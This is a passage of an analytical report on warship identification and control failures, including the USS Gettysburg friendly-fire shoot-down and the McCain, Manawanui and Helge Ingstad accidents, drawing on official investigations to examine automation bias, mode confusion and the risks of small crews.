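Gettysburg had much newer equipment. It was the first cruiser to return to sea after a years-long modernisation, which American Homefront Project's *Details remain murky on why a Navy cruiser launched a missile* (2025) calls controversial. TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* describes it as the most advanced ship left in its class. In December 2024 it was in charge of air defence for the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman and the ships sailing with it in the Red Sea, where Yemen's Houthi movement was attacking ships with drones and missiles.

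The Navy released a redacted version of its 152-page investigation in December 2025. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* gives the fullest account of the equipment. Gettysburg's IFF had several intermittent faults. Old replies stayed on the display, replies in Mode 5 (a newer encrypted mode) failed to appear, and some replies did not match the tracks the ships shared. Link 16 had also been deteriorating for weeks and dropped out repeatedly in the days and hours before the shoot-down.

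Several watchstanders had noticed these faults, but the crew did not properly report them up the chain of command. According to Air Force Times, the strike group left the IFF problems largely unaddressed.

The crew also had little practice with the aircraft they were meant to protect. Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the shoot-down. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that a shortage of refuelling ships had cut a ten-day group exercise to two days. Gettysburg reached the Red Sea on 18 December, and its crew took no part in planning the strikes on Yemen three days later. Several people on watch did not know when the strikes would happen or how the jets would return.

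### The two engagements

The strike aircraft took off about 17:00 GMT on 21 December. Link 16 failed an hour later and came back just after 21:00. The Houthis responded sooner than Gettysburg's crew expected, and commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. The change surprised Gettysburg's captain, who called his superiors to voice concern.

When the jets were ordered back to the carrier, several of the systems used to identify aircraft were unavailable or unreliable. Gettysburg had reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing. The radar on the E-2D, an early-warning aircraft overhead, also had problems. Meanwhile, a new watch was taking over in the combat information centre. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new watch did not know the IFF was malfunctioning.

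The new watch also thought that all the friendly aircraft had landed, so when two Super Hornets appeared as "unknown", the watch mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles. At 23:25 GMT, early on 22 December in the Red Sea, Gettysburg fired at the first jet. The jet's crew assumed that the missile was meant for a drone. When it turned towards them, they ejected just before it hit.

The second jet was about a minute behind the first. Its crew saw the explosion, then saw another missile turn towards them. The pilot switched on the afterburners, and the missile passed about 100 feet behind the jet. Gettysburg also tracked a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

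The mistake was visible from outside the cruiser almost immediately. At 23:25 the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols on what Gettysburg had identified as a missile, and then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, who was monitoring events for the strike group, gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. TWZ reports that people aboard the cruiser ignored or did not hear calls to stop. Both launches took place by 23:26, so only an order given within seconds could have protected the second jet. A later order could still have protected the third jet if Gettysburg had decided to fire at it.

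Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes the investigation's finding that watchstanders across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the incident. Redactions make this finding hard to verify in detail, but Truman was still conducting flight operations when Gettysburg fired, so the obvious check, asking the carrier, would have shown that jets were still in the air.

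Not knowing about the IFF fault and wrongly thinking that the jets had landed each made the other more dangerous. The formula for a missing reply shows how, again with invented figures:

| What the crew believes before the IFF query | Chance the contact is friendly, if IFF works (2% of friendly replies missing) | Chance it is friendly, if IFF is faulty (50% missing) |
|---|---|---|
| Jets are still returning (90% likely to be friendly) | 15% | 82% |
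| All jets have landed (10% likely to be friendly) | 0.2% | 5% |

The new watch reasoned as if the bottom left cell applied, when the true situation was closer to the top right. If the watch had corrected only one of its two beliefs, a hostile missile would still have seemed more likely than a friendly jet. Even so, a 5% or 15% chance of killing two colleagues would have been a good reason to make one more call.

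### What the Navy blamed

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) gives three causes for the shoot-down: too few chances for Gettysburg to train with the strike group, a lack of "forceful backup" aboard the cruiser, and a lack of cohesion across the group. Forceful backup means speaking up, and stepping in if necessary, when someone else is about to make a mistake. The summary doesn't mention IFF or Link 16.

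The investigation found the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", but the circumstances it lists include the condition of the IFF and Link 16 equipment and the poor proficiency of people on the ship and across the force. It also found that the captain could have understood and reduced both problems. Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain at the research organisation RAND, told Task & Purpose that the IFF and PPLI deficiencies meant the ship was not tracking aircraft properly and might misidentify them.

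The Aviationist reports that no mechanical failures contributed to the shoot-down, which is hard to reconcile with the IFF and radar malfunctions it describes. The Navy's spending also suggests that the technical faults mattered. Officials told reporters that the IFF problem had affected ships across the fleet, and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shoot-down correcting faults in Aegis. The Navy also started 15 training initiatives.

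A working IFF would probably have prevented the shoot-down even without better training, because the jets would have appeared as friendly. Better training and cohesion might have prevented it with the IFF still broken, but only if somebody had told the new watch about the fault or corrected their belief about the jets. The Navy's short summary leaves out the cause that would have been easiest to isolate and fix. It also makes the failure look more like a problem with one crew, although another ship with the same software could have had the same IFF fault.

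The full investigation also found that the admiral in charge of the strike group should have stopped Gettysburg from firing at the second jet. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk building up in the strike group from the state of its equipment and its lack of proficiency.

### Complacency, tolerated faults or expectation

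Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* comes closest to reporting a finding of complacency. It says investigators faulted people up and down the chain of command for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology, missing warning signs and not voicing concerns. The Air Force Times quotes the investigation on the "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working.

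Complacency only partly explains the new watch's mistake. The IFF needed a lot of checking, but they had only recently taken over, and nobody had told them it was failing. Their mistake was closer to automation bias, because they treated the lack of a friendly label as evidence that the aircraft was hostile. They should have asked about the state of the equipment, and the previous watch should have told them without being asked.

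The people who knew about the faults did not think the equipment was reliable, so they can't have been complacent in the same way. They had got used to operating with the faults. A fault that clears itself many times without harm can come to seem normal, as the low-oil alarms did on Viking Sky. Tolerance of known faults is the best explanation for why Gettysburg had no reliable way to recognise its own aircraft that night.

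The crew's expectation of an attack better explains why they saw missiles in particular. The Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023. According to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*, the strike group shot down two real anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones around the time of the incident. It was sensible to think an unknown contact might be a missile, and waiting was risky because a missile flying at 500 knots covers 20 nautical miles in less than two and a half minutes.

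Gettysburg's crew, like Vincennes's, were in a real fight, whereas in the Patriot shoot-downs the threat from anti-radiation missiles may never have existed. Vincennes's crew had the correct height on their screens and misread it, while Gettysburg's crew were missing labels. Better displays could have helped on Vincennes, but on Gettysburg they would have had to show that the IFF itself was unreliable.

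The Gettysburg shoot-down is a second test of the claim, published by Kahn and colleagues a month earlier, that the Navy tends to favour human control over automation. According to the investigation, the launch was the captain's decision, not an automatic engagement, and several qualified people were there to check it. This safeguard failed because they shared the same incomplete picture and the same false belief about the jets, so none of them provided an independent check.

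### The German frigate Hessen

In February 2024 the German frigate Hessen, which has a crew of about 240 and does not use Aegis, fired at an American drone in the Red Sea. Germany's defence ministry confirmed that the crew had been unable to match the drone to any friendly one before firing. It also confirmed that Hessen missed the drone, which was found not to be hostile only afterwards.

The ministry's public statements don't explain why the drone had no friendly identity, so the case provides little evidence about whether Hessen's crew relied too much on their equipment. Hessen's problem was identification, unlike that of the Danish frigate whose missile system failed in the same waters the following month. The case does show how voice reports can mislead a crew. Allies who say that a drone is not theirs can answer only for the aircraft they know about, so neither their denial nor a missing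 IFF reply proves that the drone isn't friendly.

### What a smaller watch would lose

On a cruiser, different people can watch the IFF, manage the data link, identify tracks and talk on the radio. On a Littoral Mission Vessel's watch of 11 or 12 people, perhaps three or four would share these jobs. Within the same two minutes, one person might have to restore a failed data link, question a pilot and decide whether a track is hostile.

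A smaller watch would also know less about recent equipment problems. Several people aboard Gettysburg knew about the IFF faults, and any of them could have told the new watch. On a small ship, the only person who knows might be a technician who is asleep when the contact appears.

In some ways a small crew might do better. It has fewer handovers, and on a ship with one command centre, the person who knows about a fault could more easily hear someone misreading a track. Gettysburg had a large crew and still lacked forceful backup. But a junior sailor on a small watch might find it harder to challenge the captain, because there may be nobody else in the room to agree with them.

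A small ship is unlikely to command air defence for a carrier group, as Gettysburg did, and would have fewer long-range missiles, if any, that it could fire by mistake. It would also depend more on other units to identify aircraft, because its own sensors usually detect less. If the data link failed, its crew might have to identify an approaching aircraft from one radar, an unanswered IFF query and, in clear weather, a camera.

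## Crews who misread their steering and engine controls

Crews can also misread their own ship's controls. In 2017 the bridge team of the American destroyer USS John S. McCain thought they had lost steering, but control had passed to the next console. The ship turned into the path of a tanker, and ten sailors died in the collision. In 2024 the officers of HMNZS Manawanui, a New Zealand survey and diving ship, thought their thrusters had failed. The autopilot was actually holding the ship on course for a reef. The ship hit the reef and sank, but everyone aboard survived.

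The crews of McCain and Manawanui both experienced mode confusion, acting on a wrong belief about which control mode was engaged or which station had control. The officer who forgot that his Patriot batteries were in automatic mode made the same kind of mistake. Both ships used conventional automation, without machine-learned models. McCain had a crew of nearly 300, while Manawanui had 45, about the same as a Visby-class corvette.

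### Which station and which mode

A crew can usually steer a warship from several places, such as the main bridge console, smaller consoles at the sides of the bridge for docking, and a compartment near the rudders called aft steering. Engine control can also move between stations, and only the station in control has any effect.

Designers can handle a transfer of control in two ways. In one, the operator at the station in control offers the function and an operator at another station accepts it. In the other, an operator at any station can take the function without an offer. Taking control is faster, which matters if there is a fire on the bridge, but someone can do it by accident.

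The helmsman at the station in control also has a choice of steering modes. An autopilot moves the rudder to hold a heading. In follow-up steering, the helmsman sets a rudder angle, such as ten degrees, and the system moves the rudder until a sensor reads that angle. In non-follow-up steering, the rudder moves for as long as the helmsman holds a switch, so this mode still works if the sensor fails.

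The position of a wheel or lever shows only what the helmsman has ordered. To find out what is happening, the helmsman has to read the label for the active station and mode, compare the ordered rudder angle with the actual one, and watch the ship's heading. A rudder can fail to follow an order for at least three reasons, and the wheel feels the same in each case.

| Reason | What the rudder or thruster does | Quick check |
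|---|---|---|
| Another station has control | Obeys that station or moves to a default position | Read the station label, then take control |
| The autopilot is on | Keeps making small movements to hold the heading | Read the mode label, then switch to manual |
| Something has broken | Stays still, swings hard over or moves erratically | Try the backup and ask someone beside the machinery what it is doing |

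It makes sense to check the station and mode first, because these checks take seconds and do no harm if the real problem is a fault.

### USS John S. McCain

The NTSB's 2019 report on the collision and the US Navy's own account from 2017 give broadly the same sequence:

1. Just before 05:20 on 21 August 2017, McCain was approaching the crowded Singapore Strait. One helmsman was handling both the steering and the throttles on a touch screen. The captain saw that he was struggling to hold the course and ordered a second sailor, the lee helmsman, to take the throttles at the next console.
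2. The steering was in backup manual mode, which let another station take control without the helmsman's agreement. While moving the throttles across, the crew unintentionally moved the steering too. The rudder went to its central position. The helmsman had been holding it slightly to the right to stay on course, so the ship began to swing left.
3. The helmsman reported that he had lost steering, and the captain ordered the ship to slow down. But the two on-screen throttles were no longer linked, and the lee helmsman slowed only the port propeller. For another 68 seconds the starboard one kept driving at the setting for 20 knots, which turned the ship further left.
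4. Control of the steering moved between stations again before sailors in aft steering finally had it, about three minutes after the helmsman's report. By then it was too late to avoid the tanker Alnic MC, whose bow struck McCain's port side and flooded compartments where sailors slept.

A red emergency-override button at the console should have returned the steering to the helm at once, but nobody pressed it.

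The NTSB attributed the collision mainly to poor oversight by the Navy, which had left the crew with too little training and inadequate bridge procedures. It listed the use of backup manual mode as a contributing cause and found that the touch-screen design had made the errors more likely. Some sailors on watch were on loan from a cruiser with a different steering system. The Navy has since decided to return to physical throttles.

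The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2019 that the captain used backup manual mode because he distrusted the computer-assisted modes. If so, his distrust led him to choose a mode without the safeguard against accidental transfers of control.

A smaller ship might avoid this particular accident. The captain could divide the helmsman's job only because a second sailor was available, and the crew made their mistake while transferring part of the job to that sailor. On a ship where one person steers and sets the speed with a single joystick, the crew doesn't need to make that transfer, but nobody is at the next console to notice other mistakes.

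### HMNZS Manawanui

On 5 October 2024, Manawanui was surveying uncharted water off the south coast of Upolu, Samoa, with 75 people aboard. Two azimuth thrusters at the stern both propelled and steered the ship. Each could swivel to push the ship in a different direction, so the crew had to turn the thrusters around to go astern.

The New Zealand Defence Force's *Court of Inquiry* presents the findings of a panel of military officers who heard 64 witnesses and reconstructed the grounding from the ship's voyage data recorder. The officer of the watch was in charge of the ship's movements, and a more senior officer was on the bridge to supervise.

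| Time | Event | Time before first contact with the reef |
|---|---|---|
| 18:11:13 | The ship turns onto a heading of 340°, towards the reef | 6 min 46 s |
| 18:13:08 | The autopilot is on | 4 min 51 s |
| 18:14:47 | The officer of the watch tries to turn to starboard, but the thrusters hold 340° | 3 min 12 s |
| 18:15:20 | An alarm on the electronic chart starts, and nobody comments on it | 2 min 39 s |
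| 18:15:57 | He tells the supervisor that there is "no steering to starboard" | 2 min 2 s |
| 18:16:43 | He orders the thrusters astern at 80% power | 1 min 16 s |
| 18:16:55 | The supervisor calls the captain to the bridge | 1 min 4 s |
| 18:17:20 | The captain arrives | 39 s |
| 18:17:59 | The ship first hits the reef, at about 10.7 knots | 0 |
| 18:18:23 | The officer of the watch reports that he has shut the engines down | 24 s after |
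| 18:27:40 | Someone switches off the autopilot, and the thrusters respond | 9 min 41 s after |

The ship travelled 365 metres after first touching the reef, then got stuck. Waves bounced the hull on the rock, and the captain ordered everyone off. The ship caught fire, capsized and sank the next day.

The orders to go astern made the ship speed up towards the reef, because the autopilot kept the thrusters facing ahead while the extra power apparently still reached the propellers. From the bridge, this would have looked like a serious malfunction. Just after the first contact, the officer of the watch shut down the engines, so nobody could have used the thrusters even if they had understood the problem.

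The Court inferred whether the autopilot was on from how the thrusters moved. In autopilot, the port thruster pointed straight ahead while the starboard one made the corrections. Under manual control, both moved. This would be fairly weak evidence by itself, and the Court heard competing explanations. But control returned as soon as someone switched off the autopilot, and the recorder picked up a voice telling the captain that "it was in auto and I didn't realise". The Court found no evidence of a power, steering or control failure.

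### Why nobody checked the autopilot

The officer of the watch knew how to switch modes. According to the Court's timeline, the ship was under manual control at 18:04, in autopilot by 18:06, back under manual control by 18:11 and in autopilot again by 18:13. The timeline does not record anyone announcing these changes. Even an expert could lose track of the mode when it changes this often.

At 18:13:36, half a minute after the last switch to autopilot, the officer of the watch and the supervisor were also discussing drills for machinery breakdowns. The officer said that a question from the supervisor had distracted him, and it may have come during this conversation. The Court thought the question should not have distracted him, but that the supervisor could have picked a better moment to ask it.

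After the ship failed to turn, two good clues suggested that the thrusters had not broken. Both thrusters stopped responding at the same moment, which points to something they shared, such as the control mode. The ship also held 340° in a wind of 20 to 25 knots, which is unlikely with a broken thruster, so something was still steering.

But the crew had a reason to suspect the thrusters. A week earlier, a thruster defect had delayed their departure from New Zealand by a day, and a recent fault makes another one easier to believe in, even after a repair.

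The crew thought a thruster control had failed. They were wrong, but following the ship's emergency card for that failure would have fixed the actual problem. The card's first step was to switch from autopilot to manual control. If that did not work, the next step was to take all thrust off the affected thruster.

The supervisor suggested using the bow thruster and then turning the other way with the help of the wind and sea. The captain arrived and heard that the ship was on full astern and not stopping, which implied that the controls were working normally and the machinery was not. She told the officer to turn instead of going astern, just as the ship hit the reef. Later, somebody selected the backup control for both thrusters and reported no response. Having more people on the bridge did not help much while they all assumed the same explanation of what was wrong.

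### A time budget

Suppose a ship is a distance *d* from danger and moving towards it at speed *v*. To avoid it, the crew needs

*t*(detect) + *t*(diagnose) + *t*(transfer) + *t*(ship) < *d*/*v*.

When a ship isn't responding as expected, the crew needs time to notice, work out why, and switch mode or station. Once the ship responds, it still needs time to turn away or stop. A ship covers half a nautical mile in five minutes at 6 knots and in about 2.7 minutes at 11 knots.

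When a danger is close, the ship needs much of the remaining distance to turn, so higher speed leaves the crew little time to think. If the danger is *d* metres ahead and the ship needs *a* metres to turn away, a crew travelling at *v* metres per second has (*d* − *a*)/*v* seconds to notice the problem, diagnose it and switch. For a ship that needs 200 metres to turn away from a danger 300 metres ahead, that is 32 seconds at 6 knots and 18 seconds at 11 knots.

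According to the Court, Manawanui was about half a mile from the reef at 18:15, moving at about 6 knots. That distance is probably rounded up, because if the ship accelerated steadily from 18:15:29 until it hit the reef, it would have covered only about 0.4 of a mile after 18:15. At a constant 6 knots, the ship would have taken four minutes to cover 0.4 of a mile. It took three, so the crew's added power made it hit the reef about a minute sooner.

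The ship was about 85 metres long. If it needed 200 to 400 metres to turn clear, which is a guess, then on the same assumption about acceleration, the last chance to switch off the autopilot came between 18:16:36 and 18:17:20. The crew had between 1 minute 49 seconds and 2 minutes 33 seconds after the first failed turn to do so.

The crew needed almost 13 minutes from the first failed turn to find out that the autopilot was on. Detecting the problem took no more than 70 seconds, since the officer reported it at 18:15:57. He may have noticed it sooner, because he asked for more power and a larger thruster angle at 18:15:29. Switching off the autopilot would have taken a few seconds. Faster thrusters or an earlier alarm would therefore have helped little unless the crew had also diagnosed the problem faster.

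A crew that can't explain a problem can sometimes gain time by slowing down. At 18:17:03 the officer of the watch called for an emergency shutdown, but the engines kept running for another 80 seconds. The reef was less than a minute away and the wind was behind the ship, so an immediate shutdown might not have prevented the grounding, but it would have reduced the speed of the impact. Shutting down the engines a minute earlier might have left enough time for somebody to check the mode.

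McCain's crew had a similar amount of time, about three minutes, between the report of lost steering and the collision. Pressing the override button would have taken about a second.

### The twelve contributing factors

The Court named twelve factors that made the grounding more likely. It did not look for a single root cause because it thought that would hide how several weaknesses had combined. Some of the factors help explain why the ship was working so close to a reef, and others why the crew misread the controls. The last column below is an interpretation, not part of the Court's findings.

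| Factor | What the Court found | What it helps explain |
|---|---|---|
| Training and experience | Key officers lacked training specific to the ship | Both |
| Survey planning | The senior surveyor was not qualified for the job, and her team wrote no plan despite weeks of notice | Closeness to the reef |
| Orders and procedures | Some were missing, and others contradicted each other | Both |
| Risk management | The crew did not properly identify or reduce the risks of the survey | Closeness to the reef |
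| Force generation, or preparing a ship to deploy | The ship had never completed a full work-up, a period of training and assessment | Both |
| Operational release | There was no evidence that the Navy had cleared the ship for survey work | Closeness to the reef |
| Supervision | The supervisor's role was unclear, and he did not understand the ship well enough | Misread controls |
| Violations | People broke existing rules on navigation, risk and training | Both |
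| Haste | Better planning would have avoided the time pressure | Closeness to the reef |
| Leadership | Those responsible for readiness, planning and risk did not do enough | Both |
| Distraction | The supervisor raised a question at a bad moment | Misread controls |
| Hollowness | Gaps in staffing left the Navy meeting the same demands with a lean, inexperienced workforce | Both |

The training gaps are the most relevant to the autopilot. The Royal New Zealand Navy is supposed to certify, through a "platform endorsement", that an officer knows a particular ship's systems and handling. Neither the captain nor the supervisor had one for Manawanui, and the supervisor had not finished the thruster courses. The officer of the watch had one, but the Court decided he wasn't eligible for it because he had not completed the required training. Since the ship's first release for operations, nobody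 had completed an authoritative list of the qualifications its crew needed.

An officer with both the endorsement and the thruster training was aboard, but he was in the captain's cabin going over the night's orders. He and the captain reached the bridge 39 seconds before the ship hit the reef. He probably could not have found the problem in that time, but he also did not find it in the minutes that followed, so a course might not have prevented the grounding.

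Drills might have helped more. The crew had planned to practise engineering emergencies that morning but cancelled because the reef was too close. Cancelling was sensible, but it meant the ship was working somewhere its officers considered too dangerous to practise a breakdown.

In the New Zealand Defence Force's *Final Court of Inquiry into HMNZS Manawanui grounding and sinking in Samoa* (2025), the head of the Navy, Rear Admiral Garin Golding, said the fleet's ships have so little in common that people have to learn new procedures whenever they change ships. The sailors on loan to McCain had the same trouble. Manawanui was especially unusual because the Navy had bought it from a private owner in 2019 and converted it.

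### The charges

The Court of Inquiry could not find anyone guilty of an offence. On 2 March 2026, New Zealand Defence Force's *Charges laid in relation to the loss of HMNZS Manawanui* (2026) announced that three officers would face a court martial. One is charged with negligently causing the loss of a ship, and the other two with negligently permitting it. One of them also faces an alternative and a further charge of neglect of duty. The military had not yet set a trial date.

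*Court Martial for Manawanui officers* (Crisp, 2026) summarises the charge sheet as New Zealand media reported it. The officer of the watch allegedly turned towards a reef about half a mile away at about 18:13 and failed to switch off the autopilot in time. His supervisor allegedly failed to oversee him properly. The captain was allegedly away from the bridge while the ship was within a mile of a known reef, and allegedly had not ensured there was a proper plan for managing the survey's risks.

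These are allegations, and the officers had not entered pleas when PINA's *Commander Yvonne Gray and two other Navy officers charged over sinking* (2026) appeared, though a lawyer for the captain had indicated that the captain would defend the charges. The charges concern what the three officers did or failed to do, while the Court's twelve factors also cover decisions the Navy made over several years, including its failure to define what training the officers needed.

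### HMS Chiddingfold

A crew can also make the opposite mistake and trust a faulty control. In January 2024, the British minehunter HMS Chiddingfold hit another minehunter, HMS Bangor, while trying to berth in Bahrain. Nobody was hurt, but the impact tore a large hole in Bangor's side. Forces News' *Crash involving two Royal Navy warships in Bahrain caused estimated £25m* attributes the collision to a "wiring issue" on Chiddingfold. Other press reports said that someone had connected the controls wrongly, so the ship went astern when the crew ordered ahead.

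An official investigation was still under way when Forces News reported what it understood to have happened. Neither its account nor the reports of reversed controls are official findings. The investigators' findings would be needed to establish who did the wiring, whether anyone tested it and what the bridge displays showed.

If the reports are right, the fault was harder to deal with than a dead engine. An officer who sees the ship drifting astern will naturally order more power ahead, but with reversed controls this drives the ship astern faster. Near a berth the officer has very little time to react, since a ship moving at 3 knots covers 50 metres in about half a minute. Stopping the engines would be the safest response, because it works however the controls are wired.

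Crews would do better to find the fault before leaving the berth, by briefly ordering each engine ahead and astern while someone watches the shaft or the water behind the ship. A bridge indicator is useful for this check only if it measures which way the shaft is turning, because one that repeats the order would show "ahead" even if the ship were moving astern.

Manawanui's crew would have been even slower to check the autopilot if they had followed a rule of always suspecting the machinery. But a rule of always suspecting the operator could leave a crew with reversed controls, like Chiddingfold's, looking for an operator error that had not happened. In both cases, comparing the order with the ship's response would show that something was wrong, though Chiddingfold's crew might not have been able to correct the fault with any switch on the bridge.

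### A working backup on a small cargo ship

Crews sometimes recognise that something has failed but misjudge how much has failed. Schuler (2026), in *ATSB*, reports on an Australian Transport Safety Bureau investigation into the Matthew Flinders III, a cargo ship 44.6 metres long. In July 2025, while the ship was off Tasmania, a linkage arm on its rudder sensor came loose. The rudders locked hard to port, and the autopilot and follow-up steering stopped working.

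Non-follow-up steering still worked because it did not need the sensor. The engineer switched it on, but the master did not know how to use its switches on the bridge. The switches had no labels, and he had never taken part in an emergency steering drill. The ship went without normal steering for more than eight hours, until the chief engineer found the loose arm and tightened its screws.

In the meantime, the crew disconnected the rudders, centred them by hand and steered with the two propellers. They had time for this because they had more sea room than Manawanui. The failure happened about four miles north of an island, a distance that takes 40 minutes to cover at 6 knots.

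This was a civilian ship, but Frizell and Weir expect reduced crews on warships to have the kind of trouble its master had with the backup.

### Over-reliance or poor knowledge?

Poor knowledge of the controls explains the McCain collision much better than too much trust in automation does. The crew were not relying on the automation to steer for them, and the captain seems to have trusted it too little. They did not know which station had control of the steering, that the throttles were no longer linked or, in practice, how to get the steering back. A good part of the blame also lies with the design, which let one sailor take the steering from another without either intending it.

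Manawanui is less clear-cut. The officer meant to turn the ship himself and seems to have forgotten that it was on autopilot. Leaving the autopilot on while heading for a reef, without checking the mode, could still be called complacency, since a glance at the display takes almost no effort. But when the ship did not respond, he and the supervisor were too quick to conclude that it had broken, which is hard to describe as excessive trust. The New Zealand Defence Force's own summary, *Details from interim Court of Inquiry report into HMNZS Manawanui incident released* (2024), likewise traces the mistaken diagnosis of thruster failure to not realising the autopilot was on. The best explanation is that a lapse of memory started the problem and that poor training and unpractised procedures prolonged it.

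Neither explanation fits Chiddingfold well if the wiring was to blame. The officer could reasonably expect "ahead" to move the ship forward, and could not have learned that someone had reversed the controls just by being familiar with them. It is more useful to ask who connected the wires and whether anyone tested them. On the Matthew Flinders III, by contrast, the master's unfamiliarity with the backup explains nearly all of the delay.

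Unlike these crews, the bridge crew of the Norwegian frigate Helge Ingstad really did lose control of their ship's engines and rudders, after a collision in 2018. A crew that thinks it has lost control cannot tell at first whether it really has or has misread the controls. With only two people on the bridge, as Singapore plans for its Multi-Role Combat Vessel, one would have to keep working the controls and watching for other ships while the other checked the mode, called the engineers and looked for the emergency card.

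## Recovering a ship or weapon system that has partly failed

Early on 8 November 2018, the Norwegian frigate Helge Ingstad collided with the tanker Sola TS in a fjord near Bergen, and ten minutes later it ran aground. During those ten minutes, the bridge crew could not control the engines and thought they could not control the rudders either. According to the Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority's *Part two report on the collision between the frigate HNoMS ‘Helge Ingstad’* (2021), they could have used both rudders from about a minute after the collision.

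Helge Ingstad is a well-documented case of a lean-manned crew trying to find out what a damaged, highly automated ship could still do. The ship had 137 people aboard, and its automation was conventional and did not use machine learning. The collision caused most of the faults, so the case does not show automation breaking down by itself.

### What recovery demands

A crew has to find out what still works, restore power and communications, and choose a backup. If the backup is not on the bridge, they have to send someone to work the equipment by hand. These jobs depend on each other. Most of the displays that would show what still works are blank without power, and the person beside the rudder has no window, so they need communications to know which way to turn it.

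The frigate's emergency procedures, which the Norwegian investigators reproduced in an appendix, *Extract from the P-200 manual*, give an idea of how many people this takes. If the rudder does not respond:

1. The helmsman reports it, switches to non-follow-up steering and tests the rudder again.
2. If that fails, he leaves the helm and runs to the steering gear room at the stern. The electrical engineers go there too.
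3. The first to arrive tries to start the electric pumps locally, then moves the rudder with valves as the bridge gives orders by telephone.
4. If no pump starts, he opens another set of valves with a spanner and turns a hand pump. Each turn moves the rudder half a degree.

Setting the rudder to 20 degrees by hand pump takes 40 turns. Nobody may leave the room until the bridge confirms that it has control again.

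Restoring power can take much longer. Viking Sky's engineers needed 39 minutes, according to the shipping news site gCaptain, including 10 to restart and connect the first generator and another 15 to get both propulsion motors working. Even then, the Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority found, the ship had only enough power for 1 to 5 knots. A ship drifting at 2 knots would cover 1.3 nautical miles in 39 minutes.

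### Ten minutes aboard Helge Ingstad

The frigate was doing about 17 knots when the tanker's bow tore a 46-metre gash in its starboard side.

| Time | Event | Time before grounding |
|---|---|---|
| 04:01:15 | The ships collide. Power fails for about ten seconds, and the port engine shuts down | 10 min 1 s |
| 04:02:22 | Three of the four steering pumps are running, enough to move both rudders from the bridge | 8 min 54 s |
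| 04:02:30 | Engineers have filled the main posts in the machinery control room. The ship is moving at about 5 knots | 8 min 46 s |
| about 04:05 | The captain and his deputy reach the bridge | about 6 min |
| 04:05:29 | The bridge crew pull back the throttles, with no effect | 5 min 47 s |
| 04:06:16 | The rudders turn 5 to 7 degrees to port for about 20 seconds | 5 min |
| 04:08:04 | The rudders turn 10 to 12 degrees to port for about 30 seconds | 3 min 12 s |
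| about 04:09 | The officer of the watch orders full astern over the loudspeakers, then calls for the anchor | about 2 min |
| 04:11:16 | The ship runs aground before anyone can drop the anchor | 0 |

The blackout stopped the electric pumps that oiled the gears on the port side, and the protection system shut down the port engine when the oil pressure fell. The starboard engine kept running, but the collision had cut the control cables to its propeller. The propeller's blades, which swivel to change the thrust, stayed at 89% ahead. The ship therefore kept moving towards the shore, driven by an engine that the bridge could not control.

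The bridge crew tried the throttles, then the backup control and, according to the investigators' narrative, the emergency stop. The backup failed because the collision had damaged its cables too. The narrative attributes the emergency stop's failure to severed cables, but the integrated platform management system (IPMS) should have logged any activation and has no record of one. Either the signal never reached the IPMS or nobody activated the stop.

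One fault could have misled anyone watching the machinery displays. At about 04:07, the port propeller's blades swung to nearly full astern, although its engine had stopped. The ship's builder, Navantia, thinks a damaged cable short-circuited, which would have had the same effect as holding down the astern button.

### The rudders and the man beside them

The helmsman thought the rudder indicators had failed, and the starboard one very probably had. He moved the controls, saw no change of course and reported that the rudder was not responding, but the IPMS log recorded both rudders moving as he ordered.

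At 5 knots, the ship covered only about 50 metres in the 20 seconds that the first rudder order lasted, less than half its own length. A small rudder angle would not have changed the heading much in that distance, and the crew had little to judge the change by, because it was dark and the blackout had stopped the radar from transmitting. They may have concluded that a working rudder had failed because they did not give it long enough to take effect. A larger angle, held for longer, would have been a better test, although it might not have turned the ship in time. The investigators also found no sign that anyone had tried non-follow-up steering, the first check in the procedure.

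An assistant was already on watch in the steering gear room. The gear looked undamaged to him and its pumps were running. He tried to tell the bridge this over a sound-powered telephone, which needs no electricity, but the message did not get through. He heard somebody on the bridge speaking but received no order to steer, and the bridge crew thought he could not hear them. Technicians later found no fault likely to have stopped the telephone from working.

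Communication with the machinery control room was also poor. The main intercom had lost its settings in the blackout, and someone had to press a button on each unit to restore them. The investigators thought the crew could have finished this by about 04:05. When an engineer telephoned the bridge, the line was engaged. After another failed call at about 04:06, the engineers decided to concentrate on the flooding.

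When the order for full astern finally came over the loudspeakers, two people in the control room heard it, but the operator in charge of propulsion did not. The order was also unclear to the crew in the aft generator room, which had a panel for setting the propeller blades by hand. An engine assistant there was stuffing rags into holes in the side. The bridge therefore could not communicate effectively with either room where someone might have steered or slowed the ship by hand.

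The procedures made this harder by sending the same people to two places. If the ship loses propulsion or steering, the captain and the marine engineer officer should go to the bridge. In a general alarm, the captain goes to the combat information centre and the engineer runs damage control from the machinery control room. After the collision, both rules applied. The engineer stayed to deal with the flooding, so the bridge lacked the person best able to explain the engines.

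### Backups that were not ready in time

The ship had other ways to move. Technicians later found no fault that would have stopped the crew from restarting the port engine, and no sign that the gas turbine was unusable. The frigate also had a bow thruster for emergencies, but it needed about a megawatt, more than the one generator supplying its switchboard could provide. The second generator did not come on until 04:13:53, more than two and a half minutes after the grounding, possibly because someone first had to reset its switches by hand. A crew told that power is back may therefore still not have enough to run a backup system.

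Both the collision and the switchboard setting contributed to the blackout. The ship had two main switchboards, which the crew could run separately or joined. After another frigate blacked out in 2015 with its switchboards joined, the frigates received an order to keep them separate, but Helge Ingstad was sailing with them joined. The Navy's own inquiry called this an important factor in the blackout, although it added that the setting was consistent with the design.

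### Remote valves and open doors

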